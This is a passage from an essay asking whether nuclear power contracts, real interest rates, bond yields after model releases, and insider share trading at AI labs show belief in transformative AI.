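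Technology companies' nuclear power contracts are good evidence that they expect to run a lot of computers in the 2040s, but poor evidence of what they expect the computers to do. An executive who expected models to stop improving but cloud computing to keep growing could still sign one. Microsoft had also promised to cut its carbon emissions, which makes nuclear power attractive whatever the electricity is used for. The owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan lined up electricity cooperatives as its buyers, so a restart doesn't need a technology company behind it.

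### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose a check that doesn't involve insiders at all, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save. So do people who expect it to kill them. If either belief were widespread, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. In the standard formula,

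r = ρ + θg,

r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money matters less as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Uncertainty greatly shrinks the effect. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then has a 50% chance of jumping to 30% for the following twenty, the 30-year rate in the same model should be about 5.3% instead of 3%. With a 20% chance, it should be only about 3.7%. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would also give about 5.3%, since the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to its owner after either extinction or such a jump in growth.

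The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in January 2023, when the argument first appeared, to roughly 2.5% at the end of 2025. A modest probability of transformative AI would produce a rise of about that size, but so could government deficits or borrowing to build data centers.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at shorter periods and finds that long-term yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory, this means investors came to think explosive growth or catastrophe was less likely, which is an odd response to better models. There were few releases, so other news may explain some of the decline.

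There are two good objections to reading low rates as disbelief. AI could itself push rates down, because workers who fear for their jobs may save more and, in Caballero's model, AI shifts income toward people who save a lot. Or bond investors may be wrong, as most forecasters of AI have been lately. The check also covers only extreme outcomes. AI could keep improving for years and earn its owners trillions of dollars without economic growth coming near 30%.

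### Costly, specific and visible

An action is most useful as evidence if it costs the individual something, depends on scaling in particular, and is visible to outsiders.

| Action | Costly to the individual? | Specific to scaling? | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares under a plan | No | No | Yes |
| Buying shares with one's own money | Yes, if the sum is large for the buyer | Partly, at a lab | Yes, for executives and directors |
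| Keeping lab shares when a buyer is available | Yes | Partly | Only as a total |
| Turning down a rival's offer | Yes | Partly | Only through leaks |
| Leaving to pursue another method | Sometimes | More than most | Yes, but rarely the terms |
| Listing a lab or delaying | Mostly not | No | Yes |
| Signing a long power contract | No, shareholders pay | No | Yes |

No row has a plain yes in all three columns. Keeping lab shares comes closest in principle, because so much of a lab's value depends on better models. But the researchers who know most don't have to report their trades. Novaknown notes that Anthropic's employees and other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first trade, and outsiders can't tell how many did.

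Dario and Daniela Amodei do have to report their share sales. From about mid-May 2027 the founders can sell 29% of their shares, which would be worth over $5 billion per founder at late-November prices. The motive for a sale may still be unclear, because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Sales that paid for donations would reveal little about the founders' beliefs about scaling. If a founder sold the full 29% and kept the money, diversification would be a much less convincing explanation than it was for the first 1.4%.
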